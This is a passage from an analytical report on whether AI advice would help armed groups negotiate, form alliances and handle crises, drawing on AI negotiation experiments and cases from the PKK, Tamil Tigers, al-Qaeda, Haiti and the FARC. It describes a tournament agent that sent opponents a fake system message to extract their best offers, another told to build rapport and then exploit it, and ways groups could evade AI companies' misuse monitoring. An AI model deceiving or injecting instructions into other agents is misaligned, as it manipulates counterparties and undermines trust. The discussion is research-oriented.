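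A rebel leader whose questions looked like a mediator's would be much harder to notice. His group might also split the work among several users and AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that an operation may use different models at different stages, and Boko Haram's units held accounts with several providers. Each company would then see only some of the group's questions, and none would see those put to an open-weight model on the group's own machine.

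Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its examples as the most notable and novel it found, and a few questions about a ceasefire would be unlikely to qualify. The absence of armed groups from these reports therefore reflects what developers look for more than what commanders ask.

OpenAI responded to Juelich's findings in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), saying that it prohibits terrorist activity, can disable accounts and works with law enforcement when it detects misuse. Anthropic said that it uses automated safeguards and specialist investigators. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the newspaper that the relevant information is scattered among companies, intelligence agencies and researchers, and proposed a centre where they could safely combine it. Most discussion of such a centre concerns attacks,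 but it could also help with the missing political evidence. For example, matching the units' accounts to the interviews could show whether the people who asked how to plan a raid had also asked what to demand for a hostage.

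## Negotiation advice

An armed group that negotiates with a government is trying to get more than it would by fighting on. An adviser can help by improving the group's fallback if the talks fail, or by working out what the government will accept. The adviser can also look for trades that make an agreement worth more to both sides, or help the group drag out the talks while it prepares for war. Researchers have tested AI systems on several of these tasks, though with buyers, sellers and job candidates rather than armed groups.

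### A worked example

Suppose an agreement would be worth 100 points, to be divided between the group and the government. If the talks fail, the group gets 20 points and the government gets 30, so an agreement creates a surplus of 50. Economists often assume that two equally capable negotiators split the surplus evenly, which would give the group 45 points (20 + 25) and the government 55 (30 + 25).

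An adviser might suggest that the group threaten to seize a border crossing and collect the customs duties there if the talks fail. If the group could carry out this threat, its fallback rises from 20 to 30. The surplus shrinks to 40, and each side gets its fallback plus 20, which comes to 50 each. The threat has shifted 5 points from the government to the group.

Another adviser might look for trades. Perhaps the group cares most about getting its prisoners home, and the government about reopening a road. If each side gives up things that matter more to the other, the total could rise to 120. The surplus is then 70 and each side gets its fallback plus 35, so the group has 55 and the government 65. Each side gains 10 points, which for the group is twice what it gained from the threat.

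| | Group gets | Government gets | Group's loss if it returns to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 45 | 55 | 25 |
| Threat raises the group's fallback to 30 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Trades raise the total to 120 | 55 | 65 | 35 |

Peaceful advice can therefore strengthen a group more than coercive advice does, though it won't always. In this model the group gains half a point for every point added to the total or to its own fallback. The trades did better only because they added 20 points to the total, while the threat added 10 to the group's fallback. A threat that also cut the government's fallback from 30 to 20 would give the group 55 points, as many as the trades, and leave the government with 45.

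The trades leave the group stronger, but they also give it more reason to keep the agreement, because it would lose 35 points by going back to war, compared with 20 after the original threat. This assumes that it can't keep the benefits and fight anyway, which is sometimes false, since released prisoners can rejoin their old units.

Better information can change the result without any threat or trade. If the group wrongly believed that the government's fallback was 40, it would expect an even split to give it 40 points and might settle for that instead of 45. Underestimating the government's fallback is worse for the group. The government will not accept less than 30, so a group that thinks the government is desperate and holds out for 75 gets no agreement and is left with its own fallback of 20.

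Delay helps an armed group only if it improves the group's fallback relative to the government's. A group that rearms during a ceasefire while the government does not might raise its fallback to 30, which would have the same effect as the threat. If the government rearms just as effectively, the two changes may cancel out.

### How well AI systems bargain

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025) reports the largest experiment, a tournament modelled on a 1980s contest between computer strategies for cooperation. More than 250 people wrote instructions for AI agents, which all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agents then negotiated with one another over 180,000 times. Some negotiations were only about price, such as the sale of a chair. Others, between a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a candidate, covered several issues, so the agents could increase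 their combined gains by trading concessions.

The researchers had another AI model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached agreement more often, which earned them more points overall in negotiations with several issues. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents got less than cold ones, and dominant agents got more.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which one entrant told to be ruthless. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to gain much. The worked example shows why. A group that demands 60 points instead of 45 gains 15 if the government gives in but loses 25 if the talks collapse. The demand improves the group's expected result only if it succeeds more than five times in eight.

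The tournament's winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation, working through its goals, the importance of every issue and its walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. A commander could easily ask a chatbot for the same preparation. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a fake system message that tricked them into listing their best offers. This trick wouldn't work on human negotiators such as government ministers, and the AI agents that fell for it rated Inject+Voss among the worst to deal with.

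Each negotiation was a one-off, so the tournament couldn't test how a cheated opponent would behave in the next one. Governments and rebels often negotiate with each other for decades. A group that demanded too much in one ceasefire might find the next one much harder to get.

GPT-4o-mini is also far behind today's models, and better models seem to bargain better. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which only the buyer knew how much demand there was for a product. More capable models created more value. The weakest models accepted contracts that were worse for them than no deal in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% or less for the middling and strongest models. A group that took advice from a weak model could likewise accept a deal that left it worse off than refusing.

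Small models made other mistakes that were just as basic. In the price negotiations of *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), the seller could accept $225,000 or more. Human pairs settled at about $230,000, the middle of the possible range. Two small OpenAI models drifted to $225,000 whether they were buying or selling, and some AI sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price despite instructions not to. This matters for armed groups because a model small enough to run on a laptop in the bush will often be one of the weaker ones.

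Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared models in trades of real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell for them. In two of the four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large because half of the items cost $12 or less.

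The people with the weaker agent did not notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. A commander's claim that a chatbot helped him negotiate is therefore poor evidence of uplift. Instructions to bargain aggressively also made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. This small pilot among colleagues can't rule out a modest effect, but the choice of model clearly mattered more.

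Good information doesn't guarantee a good bargain either. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told some AI agents what the other side wanted. The agents understood this early and accurately but did not reliably get better terms. They often gave the other side what it valued without asking for enough in return, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. In the worked example, an AI adviser with this weakness might correctly tell the group that the government badly wants the road open, then recommend opening it in return for very little.

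A strong model can compete with human negotiators. *PieArena* (2026) set GPT-5 against business students who had taken a semester-long negotiation course and had just been coached for this kind of exercise. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8% of the value and GPT-5 took 46.2%. The sample was only 40, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Few commanders have taken such a course, but many have bargained for their lives, and no experiment compares AI with people who have that sort of experience.

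### Advice to a human negotiator

A commander is unlikely to let a chatbot negotiate for him, so it matters more whether AI helps a person who still makes the decisions. The best experiment on this had fairly discouraging results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an AI adviser suggested each move, in another an AI coach commented on the player's own plan, and in a third the player could hand a turn over to the AI.

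In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the largest possible gain. Access to the adviser raised this by an estimated 0.6 percentage points and access to the coach by 2.6, but neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Letting the AI act alone raised it by 8.4 points, though this result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the three comparisons. When players were asked which kind of help they would want next time, 44% chose the adviser and 19% chose the AI that acted for them.

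The adviser's suggestions were good. When players had the adviser, accepted trades that came from its suggestions produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that people devised alone. But players changed or ignored many of the suggestions and went back to cautious swaps, such as one chip for one chip. This corresponds to the step in the earlier illustration where leaders decide whether to adopt advice.

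The game may understate how much advice can help negotiators. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal and spent more than ten of them waiting for the model, which was only slightly better at the game than people. A commander preparing for talks has weeks in which he can ask the chatbot to explain a suggestion, show it to his deputies and come back with their objections.

By contrast, *When AI Joins the Table*, a study of 120 senior executives, reports large gains from AI. When only one side had AI, buyers with it got 48.2% better deals than their counterparts, and sellers with it got 40.6% better deals. When both sides had it, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than in negotiations without AI. These effects are very large for such a small sample, and the author promotes AI negotiation services, so the study's results deserve less weight than those of Zhu and colleagues. Still, it's plausible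 that executives with time to use the advice gain more than strangers trading chips under a time limit.

The result with AI on both sides is more interesting for peace talks. If a government and a rebel group both used AI to look for trades, both could end up better off without either needing to gain an advantage over the other. If only the rebels used it, they might use the same skill to get a larger share.

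### A neutral adviser for both sides

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes a Stanford experiment in which an AI served both sides at once. In pairs, 344 Americans negotiated the sale of a web address. After some of the pairs had agreed on a deal, an AI interviewed each person privately and proposed a revised version, which replaced the original only if both accepted it.

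Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. In 73 of the 75, the proposal left the price unchanged and added other terms, such as a payment date or help with the transfer, which the negotiators had rarely thought of. People who received a proposal rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who kept their first deal. Some of the difference may come from the attention the first group received, because the comparison group had no interview. Nobody checked whether the new terms were worth anything later.

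This is the kind of gain that takes the total from 100 to 120, and it is often possible. Yang and Nyarko cite an analysis of 32 earlier studies, which found that two parties who wanted the same thing on an issue failed to agree on it about one time in five. Older negotiation software found such gains much less often. In one study, 163 pairs had a deal that could have been better for both sides, and only 21 of them improved it. That software used preferences that people had entered as numbers before negotiating, and they had to reopen the deal themselves.

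The timing of the interviews matters too. A buyer who urgently needs the web address will hide her urgency while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, she can mention her deadline, and the seller may also want to finish quickly.

Peace agreements are less secure than a sale. If a rebel leader admitted to the AI after a ceasefire that he was short of fuel, and the government found out, it would know when to attack. He would have to trust the AI, the company running it and everyone with access to its records. The method may therefore suit details such as prisoner lists and road openings better than anything that exposes a military weakness.

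### Training rebels to negotiate

People taught rebels to negotiate long before chatbots existed. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights organisation, wanted to train members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) to resolve disputes peacefully through international law, according to the judgment excerpted in ICRC's *United States of America, Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Outside organisations also ran workshops for Darfur's rebel movements during the peace efforts of the 2000s.

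It is hard to say what such training achieves. When the Darfur talks in Abuja ended in May 2006, only one of the three rebel delegations signed the agreement, and the fighting went on. The refusals could mean that the rebels needed more training, or that training had worked, since a well-trained negotiator should be able to recognise a bad offer and refuse it. Groups that accept training may also have been inclined to settle already, and any later agreement would then make the training look more useful than it was.

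*Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025), an experiment on ordinary workplace negotiations, made a better comparison by dividing 267 people among a specialised AI coach, ordinary ChatGPT and a printed handbook. A rebel group could also have a handbook, so this is close to the comparison needed to measure uplift. But the experiment measured how prepared and confident people felt, which may not reflect how well they would negotiate. The managers in the food-waste trial became more confident without producing better plans. A similar trial with rebels would have to follow them into actual talks, and there are too few talks for that.

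### Do talks buy time for war?

Some people who negotiate don't want an agreement. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, wrote in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964) that governments also negotiate for side effects, such as gathering intelligence, making propaganda or deceiving the other side. Rebels can do the same, and the US Supreme Court relied partly on this concern when it upheld a ban on training the PKK. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in his dissent that the majority's only evidence was a reference to a book, which apparently said just that the PKK had once suspended its armed struggle and later resumed it.

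Breyer had a point about the evidence. War may follow a ceasefire because the group was buying time, but also because it negotiated sincerely and was disappointed, its hardliners took over, or the government broke the agreement first. Better evidence that a group was buying time would be preparations for war that began while it was still promising peace. M23's predecessor, for example, hid heavy weapons when it disarmed.

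The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, who fought for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka, provide some evidence of this kind. They signed a ceasefire with the government in February 2002, with Norway as mediator, and in December the two sides agreed to explore a federal system. The Tigers suspended the talks in April 2003. One of their grievances was that they couldn't attend a donors' meeting in Washington because the United States listed them as terrorists.

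During the ceasefire the Tigers recruited fighters, including children, smuggled in weapons and acquired light aircraft, which they used to bomb government targets in 2007. But the government strengthened its forces too. In 2004 the Tigers' commander in the east, known as Colonel Karuna, broke away with thousands of fighters and later sided with the government. Full-scale fighting returned in 2006. The government formally ended the ceasefire in January 2008, and its army destroyed the Tigers in May 2009.

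If the Tigers were buying time, the Sri Lankan government made better use of it. This counts against the assumption that a pause mainly benefits the rebels, though it does not show that the Tigers were sincere in 2002, since a group can act in bad faith and still plan badly. Any judgment of the mediators' decision to pursue the ceasefire should also consider that it gave civilians several years with far less fighting.

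The PKK's record is longer and more mixed. It has fought the Turkish state since 1984, and a ceasefire it declared in 1993 collapsed within months. After Türkiye captured its founder, Abdullah Öcalan, in 1999, the PKK stopped fighting and withdrew most of its forces to northern Iraq, then resumed its campaign in 2004. Another ceasefire began in 2013. It ended in July 2015, and months of fighting followed in the cities of south-eastern Türkiye.

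The pause from 1999 to 2004 fits the buying-time theory best, since the PKK had just suffered a severe defeat and needed to recover. But it had also lost its leader and was arguing about its purpose, so it may not have known in 1999 whether it would fight again. The breakdown in 2015 is harder to interpret, because the war in neighbouring Syria had changed what both sides feared and hoped to gain.

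In May 2025, after Öcalan called for an end to the armed struggle, the PKK announced that it would disarm and disband, rather than pause again as these episodes alone would have suggested. By then the conflict had killed more than 40,000 people. On 10 August 2026 Türkiye's parliament approved a legal framework for disarmament by 468 votes to 88, according to Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). The law allows lower-ranking members who had not taken part in killings or other serious crimes to return from northern Iraq under certain conditions, but it excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders.

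The process was still incomplete when the law took effect on 18 August. The law's measures apply only after the security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist in practice and surrendered all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms this (Hürriyet Daily News, *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament*, 2026). Even then, the law defers eligible prosecutions for five or ten years. Türkiye, the United States and the European Union still listed the PKK as a terrorist organisation that month (Hürriyet Daily News, *Parliament passes key law in 'terror-free Türkiye' process*).

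This order of events requires the PKK to surrender its weapons first, which leaves it little to bargain with if a later government treats returning members more harshly. The government fears granting legal protection to people who have kept some of their weapons. An adviser to the PKK could suggest ways to hide weapons, or ways to verify their surrender that would make it safer for either side to go first. Advice on verification requires more expertise, and most of it is of little use to a group that wants to deceive its opponent.

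Stalling takes little skill. A delegation can dispute the agenda, demand a new venue or say that it must consult its commanders, and the Tamil Tigers and the PKK started and stopped talks for years without AI. AI would probably help more by making an insincere group seem sincere. In Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, one of the effective agents, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport and then use what it had learned to extract as much as possible. A rebel group planning an offensive could use its letters to a mediator to build rapport in the same way.

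## Advice on building coalitions

An ally can improve a group's position if talks fail as much as a captured border crossing can, because the group has someone to fight beside and one fewer rival to guard against. Such alliances are common. *Networks of Cooperation*, a study of rebel alliances, cites a count of 345 groups that fought in civil wars between 1946 and 2008, of which 181 (52%) cooperated with another group while fighting the government. Those groups cooperated without AI, so AI would provide uplift only if it led to alliances that would not otherwise have formed, or made alliances last longer.

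### Why armed groups join forces and fall out

Most alliances begin with a shared enemy, but the partners also have to agree on how to divide the gains if they win. This problem is central to political scientist Fotini Christia's book *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012). According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, she spent two years on field research in Afghanistan and Bosnia and analysed 53 civil wars with several sides. She found that leaders chose allies mainly by relative power, and that bitter enemies could quickly become partners. As a reviewer for ISSF summarises her theory, each group wants an alliance strong enough to win but with few partners to share the gains.

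Suppose three groups are fighting over a country. Group A has 40% of the fighters, B has 35% and C has 25%. Any two can defeat the third, and the winners divide the country in proportion to their numbers. C would get 38% in an alliance with A (25 ÷ 65) and 42% in an alliance with B (25 ÷ 60), so it prefers B. B also does better with C than with A, so the two weaker groups ally against the strongest.

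Now suppose the alliance succeeds, and B takes a region from A along with many of A's recruits. B then has 45% of the fighters, A has 30% and C still has 25%. C would get 36% if it stayed with B and 45% if it switched to A, which would welcome it. C therefore switches, and the alliance breaks up as a result of its own gains.

An adviser who foresaw this could tell B to promise C half the country before attacking. B would get less than the 58% it had expected, but more than if C changed sides. A might still make a better offer, and C would have to believe that B would keep its promise once A had lost. *Hurdles to International Terrorist Alliances* describes this problem among groups seeking partners abroad, which struggle to make credible promises because no third party can enforce them. Advice can help a little, though it cannot make a commander trust someone who has already betrayed him.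 C could insist on keeping a road that B needs, or the two could exchange small favours before relying on each other for large ones.

Ideology, as well as power, affects which armed groups cooperate. Balcells, Chen and Pischedda (2022), in *Do Birds of a Feather Flock Together?*, argue that groups appealing to the same ideological supporters are more inclined to ally, while a shared ethnic base both encourages and discourages cooperation. Blair, Chenoweth and colleagues, in *Honor Among Thieves*, found in data from 1950 to 2016 that a shared ideology, especially a religious one, helps groups keep up material cooperation under state repression. An adviser can help leaders emphasise beliefs they already share but can't give them a shared ideology.

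Popovic (2017) argues in *Inter-Rebel Alliances* that foreign sponsors also encourage alliances, particularly between groups that share a sponsor. A government that arms both groups can enforce an agreement that would otherwise have no enforcer, by threatening to cut off whichever group breaks it. A chatbot could draft an appeal to such a government, but the government would probably decide based on its own interests.

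Many alliances depend on a few people. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) reports that the loss of a leader can end a group's alliances. Ordinary management advice, such as building ties between the partners' deputies as well, might be useful here. Advice seems most likely to affect how allies divide gains and handle quarrels, and least likely to affect who their enemies and sponsors are.

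### What allies gain

In *Allying to Kill*, Horowitz and Potter (2014) argue that alliances increase a terrorist group's capacity for deadly attacks. They also find that groups prefer to ally with the strongest partners they can get, which makes the effect hard to measure. For example, there might be 100 strong groups that each kill 50 people a year and 100 weak ones that each kill 10, whether or not they have allies. If 80 of the strong groups and 20 of the weak ones have allies, the groups with allies will kill an average of 42 people a year and the others 18, even though alliances have no effect.

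*License to Kill*, a study that accounts for groups' influence on one another, finds that a group's lethality depends on how deeply it is embedded in the wider network, with little evidence that having more allies makes it more lethal. If this is right, advice that brought a group into a well-connected circle might make it much more dangerous, while two more minor partners would make little difference.

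The number of allies a group has may matter more for its survival than who those allies are. *Terrorist Group Cooperation and Longevity* (Phillips, 2014) found this pattern among groups from around the world between 1987 and 2005. It also found that cooperation was most strongly linked to longer survival in capable states and in less democratic ones, where groups should find it hardest to operate. Allies could be important for new groups, because about half of all terrorist organisations fail in their first year, according to *The Death and Life of Terrorist Networks* (Blair, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2020).

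*Enemies with Benefits* (Phillips 2015) found that violent rivalries between groups were also generally associated with longer survival, perhaps because a rival gives members another reason to stay. An adviser who persuaded two groups to end a feud would therefore not necessarily help either last longer. *Terrorist Group Survival* counts about a dozen statistical studies of why groups last and describes their results as mixed.

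Akcinaroglu's *Rebel Interdependencies and Civil War Outcomes* (2012), which covers wars from 1946 to 2008, is the study closest to a commander's main concern. Akcinaroglu found that alliances, the combined strength of a group's allies, and the credibility and durability of their commitments all shaped how wars ended. When a government had to fight many groups at once, rebels were better able to avoid defeat and keep the war going, which is different from winning it. An attempt to reproduce the analysis failed because the data file lacked the variable for the number of rebels, according to FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Rebel Interdependencies and Civil War Outcomes*, so the attempt neither confirmed nor refuted the finding.

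None of these studies can isolate the effect of advice. They compare groups that had allies with groups that did not, and advice would be only part of the reason an alliance formed.

### Al-Qaeda's advice to its commanders

Captured letters show how experienced strategists have advised armed groups about allies. In July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda in Iraq. The US government published the letter that October in ODNI's *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* (2005), expressing the highest confidence that it was genuine. Zawahiri told Zarqawi to keep popular support at least until jihadists were in power, and to give political work the same weight as fighting. He also criticised Zarqawi's attacks on Shia Muslims.

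Zarqawi carried on, and in November 2005 his group bombed three hotels in Amman. One of the bombs went off at a wedding party. A second al-Qaeda leader, Atiyah, then wrote to tell him not to kill popular Sunni leaders, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Letter Exposes New Leader* (2010) recounts. In January 2006 Zarqawi's group formed a council with five other groups, but the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Zarqawi's Group Under Pressure and Seeking Allies* notes that all of them already shared its jihadist outlook. That month insurgents killed dozens of Sunnis queuing to join the police in Ramadi. Local tribal leaders responded by organising against Zarqawi, the broadcaster RFE/RL reported.

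Zarqawi had thought about the tribes. *After Zarqawi* (Fishman, 2006) explains that he expected attacks on Shia civilians to provoke revenge against Sunnis, who would then turn to him for protection. He also feared that a more moderate ideology would weaken his group's cohesion. The bombing of a Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006 started the sectarian war he wanted, but his group was too weak to protect Sunnis from it, and they blamed him. A US air strike killed him that June. In September, several tribes in Anbar, a mainly Sunni province, announced that they would fight al-Qaeda.

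His successors did follow Zawahiri's advice to found an Islamic state before the Americans left. They declared one in October 2006 and claimed authority over the other insurgents. Fishman (2009), in *Dysfunction and Decline*, counts this among the group's main strategic mistakes, because it angered the Sunnis whose support the state needed. The leaders of al-Qaeda in Iraq thus rejected Zawahiri's sound advice and adopted his unsound advice. This suggests that the earlier illustration overestimated leaders' judgment by assuming they adopt both at the same rate.

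Seven years after Zawahiri's letter, Abdelmalek Droukdel, who led al-Qaeda's North African branch from Algeria, gave his commanders in Mali similar advice. In early 2012 they had taken over the north of the country with Ansar Dine, a local jihadist movement, and secular Tuareg separatists. That May, Droukdel told them to introduce religious law gradually and consult local elders. Within weeks the jihadists were fighting the separatists, and soon afterwards they smashed the tombs of Timbuktu's saints.

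Droukdel then wrote a long letter, which a reporter found in Timbuktu after the jihadists fled. *In Timbuktu, al-Qaida left behind a manifesto* (Callimachi, 2013) reports that he called the war with the separatists "a major mistake" and asked his commanders to make peace with them. He wanted alliances with tribes and rebel movements of every ideology, partly so that al-Qaeda would not take all the blame if the project failed. He also told his men to pose as a local movement and hide their wider aims. He warned that a foreign army would probably intervene. French troops did so in January 2013, and the separatists fought on their side. According to an analysis published by the Combating Terrorism Center, events had confirmed at least part of his argument.

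Droukdel's advice may have had some effect. Callimachi reports only one amputation in Timbuktu during the ten months of jihadist rule, compared with a dozen or more in Gao, which was run by an offshoot that did not answer to him. But two cities are a small sample, and residents of Timbuktu said the destruction of the tombs had turned them against the jihadists anyway.

In both countries, commanders had been warned which actions would alienate their allies and took them anyway. They disagreed with their leaders about aims, had rivalries with one another and were too far away for their leaders to control. FPRI's *Al Qaeda Doesn't Follow Its Own Lessons Learned* (2013) adds that the fighters' elitism probably made compromise with local groups difficult. A chatbot could have delivered Droukdel's advice faster than a courier, but this would have helped only if the commanders had been willing to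 follow it.

There are reasons not to generalise too far. Leaders write long letters of complaint when commanders disobey, so advice that commanders followed leaves less evidence. Ignorance also did some damage in Iraq, where one of the group's own commanders listed a failure to understand the Iraqi people among its mistakes. A foreign fighter who could have asked a modern AI about tribal customs and smuggling rights in Anbar might have caused less offence.

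### The alliance Droukdel wanted

Jihadists and separatists in Mali eventually joined forces again. JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate formed from four groups in 2017, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a secular separatist movement, attacked six cities together on 25 April 2026. They killed the defence minister and captured the northern town of Kidal. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026) calls the two groups "force multipliers for each other". The same report puts deaths from militant attacks at 3,435 in the first seven months of 2026, 35% more than in the same period of 2024. The alliance can't explain all of the increase, since JNIM was already growing and had begun blockading the capital's fuel supplies in 2025.

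Droukdel's letter had been public for thirteen years by then. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) reports that some analysts trace the alliance to a 2013 directive from Zawahiri, while other sources call it opportunism. Opportunism seems more likely, because the separatists had lost Kidal in November 2023 and needed a better-armed partner to retake it.

The alliance already has most of the weaknesses described above. The FLA wants an independent secular state, while JNIM wants Islamic rule. An FLA spokesman says they have agreed to let communities choose their version of religious law after independence. One FLA leader favours a merger, but another wants only military coordination. Within JNIM, cooperation between Tuareg and Fulani fighters depends on the relationship between two men. In July the allies failed to take the town of Anéfis. An AI could quickly list these problems for either group, but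 the leaders have known one another for years and are surely aware of the problems already.

### Viv Ansanm

Rival gangs in Haiti needed no common ideology to form an alliance. The two main gang coalitions in the capital, Port-au-Prince, were the G9, led by a former policeman, Jimmy Chérizier, and G-Pep. They had fought each other for years. In July 2022 the United Nations reported more than 470 people killed, injured or missing after ten days of fighting in the Cité Soleil district. In September 2023 the gangs announced an alliance called Viv Ansanm, meaning "Live Together". It soon faltered, and by November its members were fighting in Cité Soleil again.

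The alliance revived at the end of February 2024, while Prime Minister Ariel Henry was in Kenya arranging for foreign police to fight the gangs. Gangs simultaneously attacked police stations, the airport and government buildings across the capital. They broke open the two largest prisons, and more than 4,000 inmates escaped. Henry could not return because the airport was shut, and on 11 March he announced he would resign.

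The alliance seems to have helped the gangs coordinate. They could attack the state with fighters who had been guarding their borders against each other, and the police could not defend every target. The UN counted at least 5,601 deaths from gang violence in 2024, over 1,000 more than in 2023. Some of those killings had little to do with the alliance's strategy. In December, one gang leader had at least 207 people killed, most of them elderly, apparently because he blamed witchcraft for his son's illness.

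The alliance gained less politically. It helped to remove a prime minister, but the transitional council that replaced him gave it no seat, and in May 2025 the United States designated it a terrorist organisation.

A chatbot would probably have added little to the decision to unite, since the arrival of a foreign force gave the gangs an obvious common enemy. Advice might have been more useful in the autumn of 2023, when the first version of the pact was falling apart. An adviser could have suggested a way to settle disputes, such as a panel of leaders from both sides that met before anyone retaliated. That might have brought the attacks forward by some months, but it would also have spared people in Cité Soleil another round of fighting. The same advice could therefore have saved some lives and led to other deaths.

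### Uniting rebels to make peace

Mediators often want armed groups to unite, because a government that makes peace with one faction may still be at war with others. In 2006 the political scientist David Cunningham found that civil wars last longer when more parties can block a settlement. An alliance can reduce the number of separate demands, and a joint leadership can order all the allied factions to stop fighting.

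El Salvador is a good case for this view. Five left-wing guerrilla groups united in 1980 as the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN), with Cuba's encouragement. The front fought the government for more than a decade, and its unity made it a more formidable enemy. It also negotiated as a single group and signed a peace agreement in January 1992. The ceasefire held, and the front disarmed and became a political party. By 1992 the advice to unite looked more like help with peace, although anyone judging it by its effects in 1981 would have called it help with war.

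Darfur shows how the practice can fail. After the Abuja talks, the rebels split into more factions, and outside governments and mediators encouraged the smaller ones to merge. About ten of them formed the Liberation and Justice Movement in 2010, which signed an agreement with Sudan's government in Doha the next year. But the movement had few fighters. The strongest rebel groups, which were doing most of the fighting, refused to sign, and the war continued.

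Unity among rebels may also be less necessary than it seems. In 2008, the peace researcher Desirée Nilsson found that rebels who signed an agreement were no more likely to return to war when other groups were left out, apparently because they had expected those groups to keep fighting. A mediator might therefore do better to accept a partial peace than to spend a year assembling a coalition that is united mainly in name.

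A coalition that mediators help build can outlast the peace agreement. In northern Mali, separatist groups negotiated together as the Coordination of Azawad Movements and signed an agreement with the government in 2015. The military government abandoned it in January 2024. Later that year, several of the groups merged to form the FLA, which now fights alongside JNIM.

### Tests of AI as an ally and adviser

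The closest thing to a test of AI advice on coalitions comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete to control Europe. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises. In 2022 the technology company Meta presented Cicero, an AI system that played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double the human players' average, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

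Feng Gu, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues later turned Cicero into an adviser that suggested moves and messages to human players. In a dozen games, some of its advice helped novices to compete with experienced players and occasionally to beat them. This result is more encouraging than that of the chip-trading experiment, in which access to an adviser made almost no difference. But the trial was very small, and Diplomacy players can see exactly how strong the others are, while a commander can only guess.

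Another study, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, suggests that Cicero won mainly through its choice of moves and was weaker than people at persuasion and deception. This may no longer hold, because today's models are much better at conversation. If it still holds, AI would be better at identifying which ally a commander should approach than at helping him win that ally's trust.

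## Crisis management advice

An armed group's leaders usually have days or weeks to think about negotiations and alliances, but they may have only hours to respond to an air strike or the death of a commander. An AI adviser that answers at once is most tempting in those hours. The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), which fought the Colombian state from 1964 until a peace agreement in 2016, went through most of the crises an armed group can face. Its mistakes give some idea of what good advice could have changed and who would have benefited.

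### Retaliation, hostages, atrocities and lost leaders

In December 2014, while negotiating with the government in Havana, the FARC declared a unilateral ceasefire. The following April, one of its units killed eleven soldiers. The government resumed bombing, and in May an air strike killed 26 guerrillas. The FARC called off its ceasefire the next day and began attacking pipelines and power lines, including one that supplied the port city of Buenaventura. In July it declared another ceasefire, and this time the government cut back its bombing in return.

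An adviser could have proposed that exchange in May, before the FARC retaliated. This would have spared civilians several weeks of blackouts and spills, and spared the FARC much public anger. But an adviser who wanted the group to win the war might also have begun by telling it to wait, so that it could strike later when the army was less alert. Waiting is not always right, because a group that never answers an attack may invite more of them.

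Hasty decisions are more dangerous when an armed group holds hostages. In June 2007, FARC guards shot eleven captive politicians after apparently mistaking another guerrilla unit for a rescue force. Requiring guards to confirm an attack before acting might have saved the captives, which would also have preserved the FARC's leverage. In 2012 the group freed its last ten captive soldiers and police officers and renounced kidnapping for ransom, and later that year it and the Colombian government announced peace talks. Advice on arranging a safe release through a neutral organisation such as the ICRC is therefore valuable to everyone involved, whereas advice on getting the most in exchange for a captive helps only the group and may lead it to take more captives.

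When someone accuses a group of an atrocity, its leaders can investigate the accusation or deny it. In May 2002 a FARC mortar hit a church in Bojayá where villagers were sheltering from a battle with paramilitaries, and killed about 80 of them. The FARC at first blamed the paramilitaries for hiding among civilians. It did not hold a ceremony in the town to ask for forgiveness until December 2015. Ten months later, about 96% of Bojayá's voters supported the peace agreement, which the country as a whole narrowly rejected. But people who had suffered from the war also had other reasons to want it to end.

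AI probably offers more uplift here than in the other crises, at least to a group that chooses denial. Such a group needs a convincing press statement in good English, which is the kind of narrow writing task where AI has helped weak performers most. AI helps less if the group decides to admit a massacre and punish the commander responsible, because that takes authority a chatbot can't supply.

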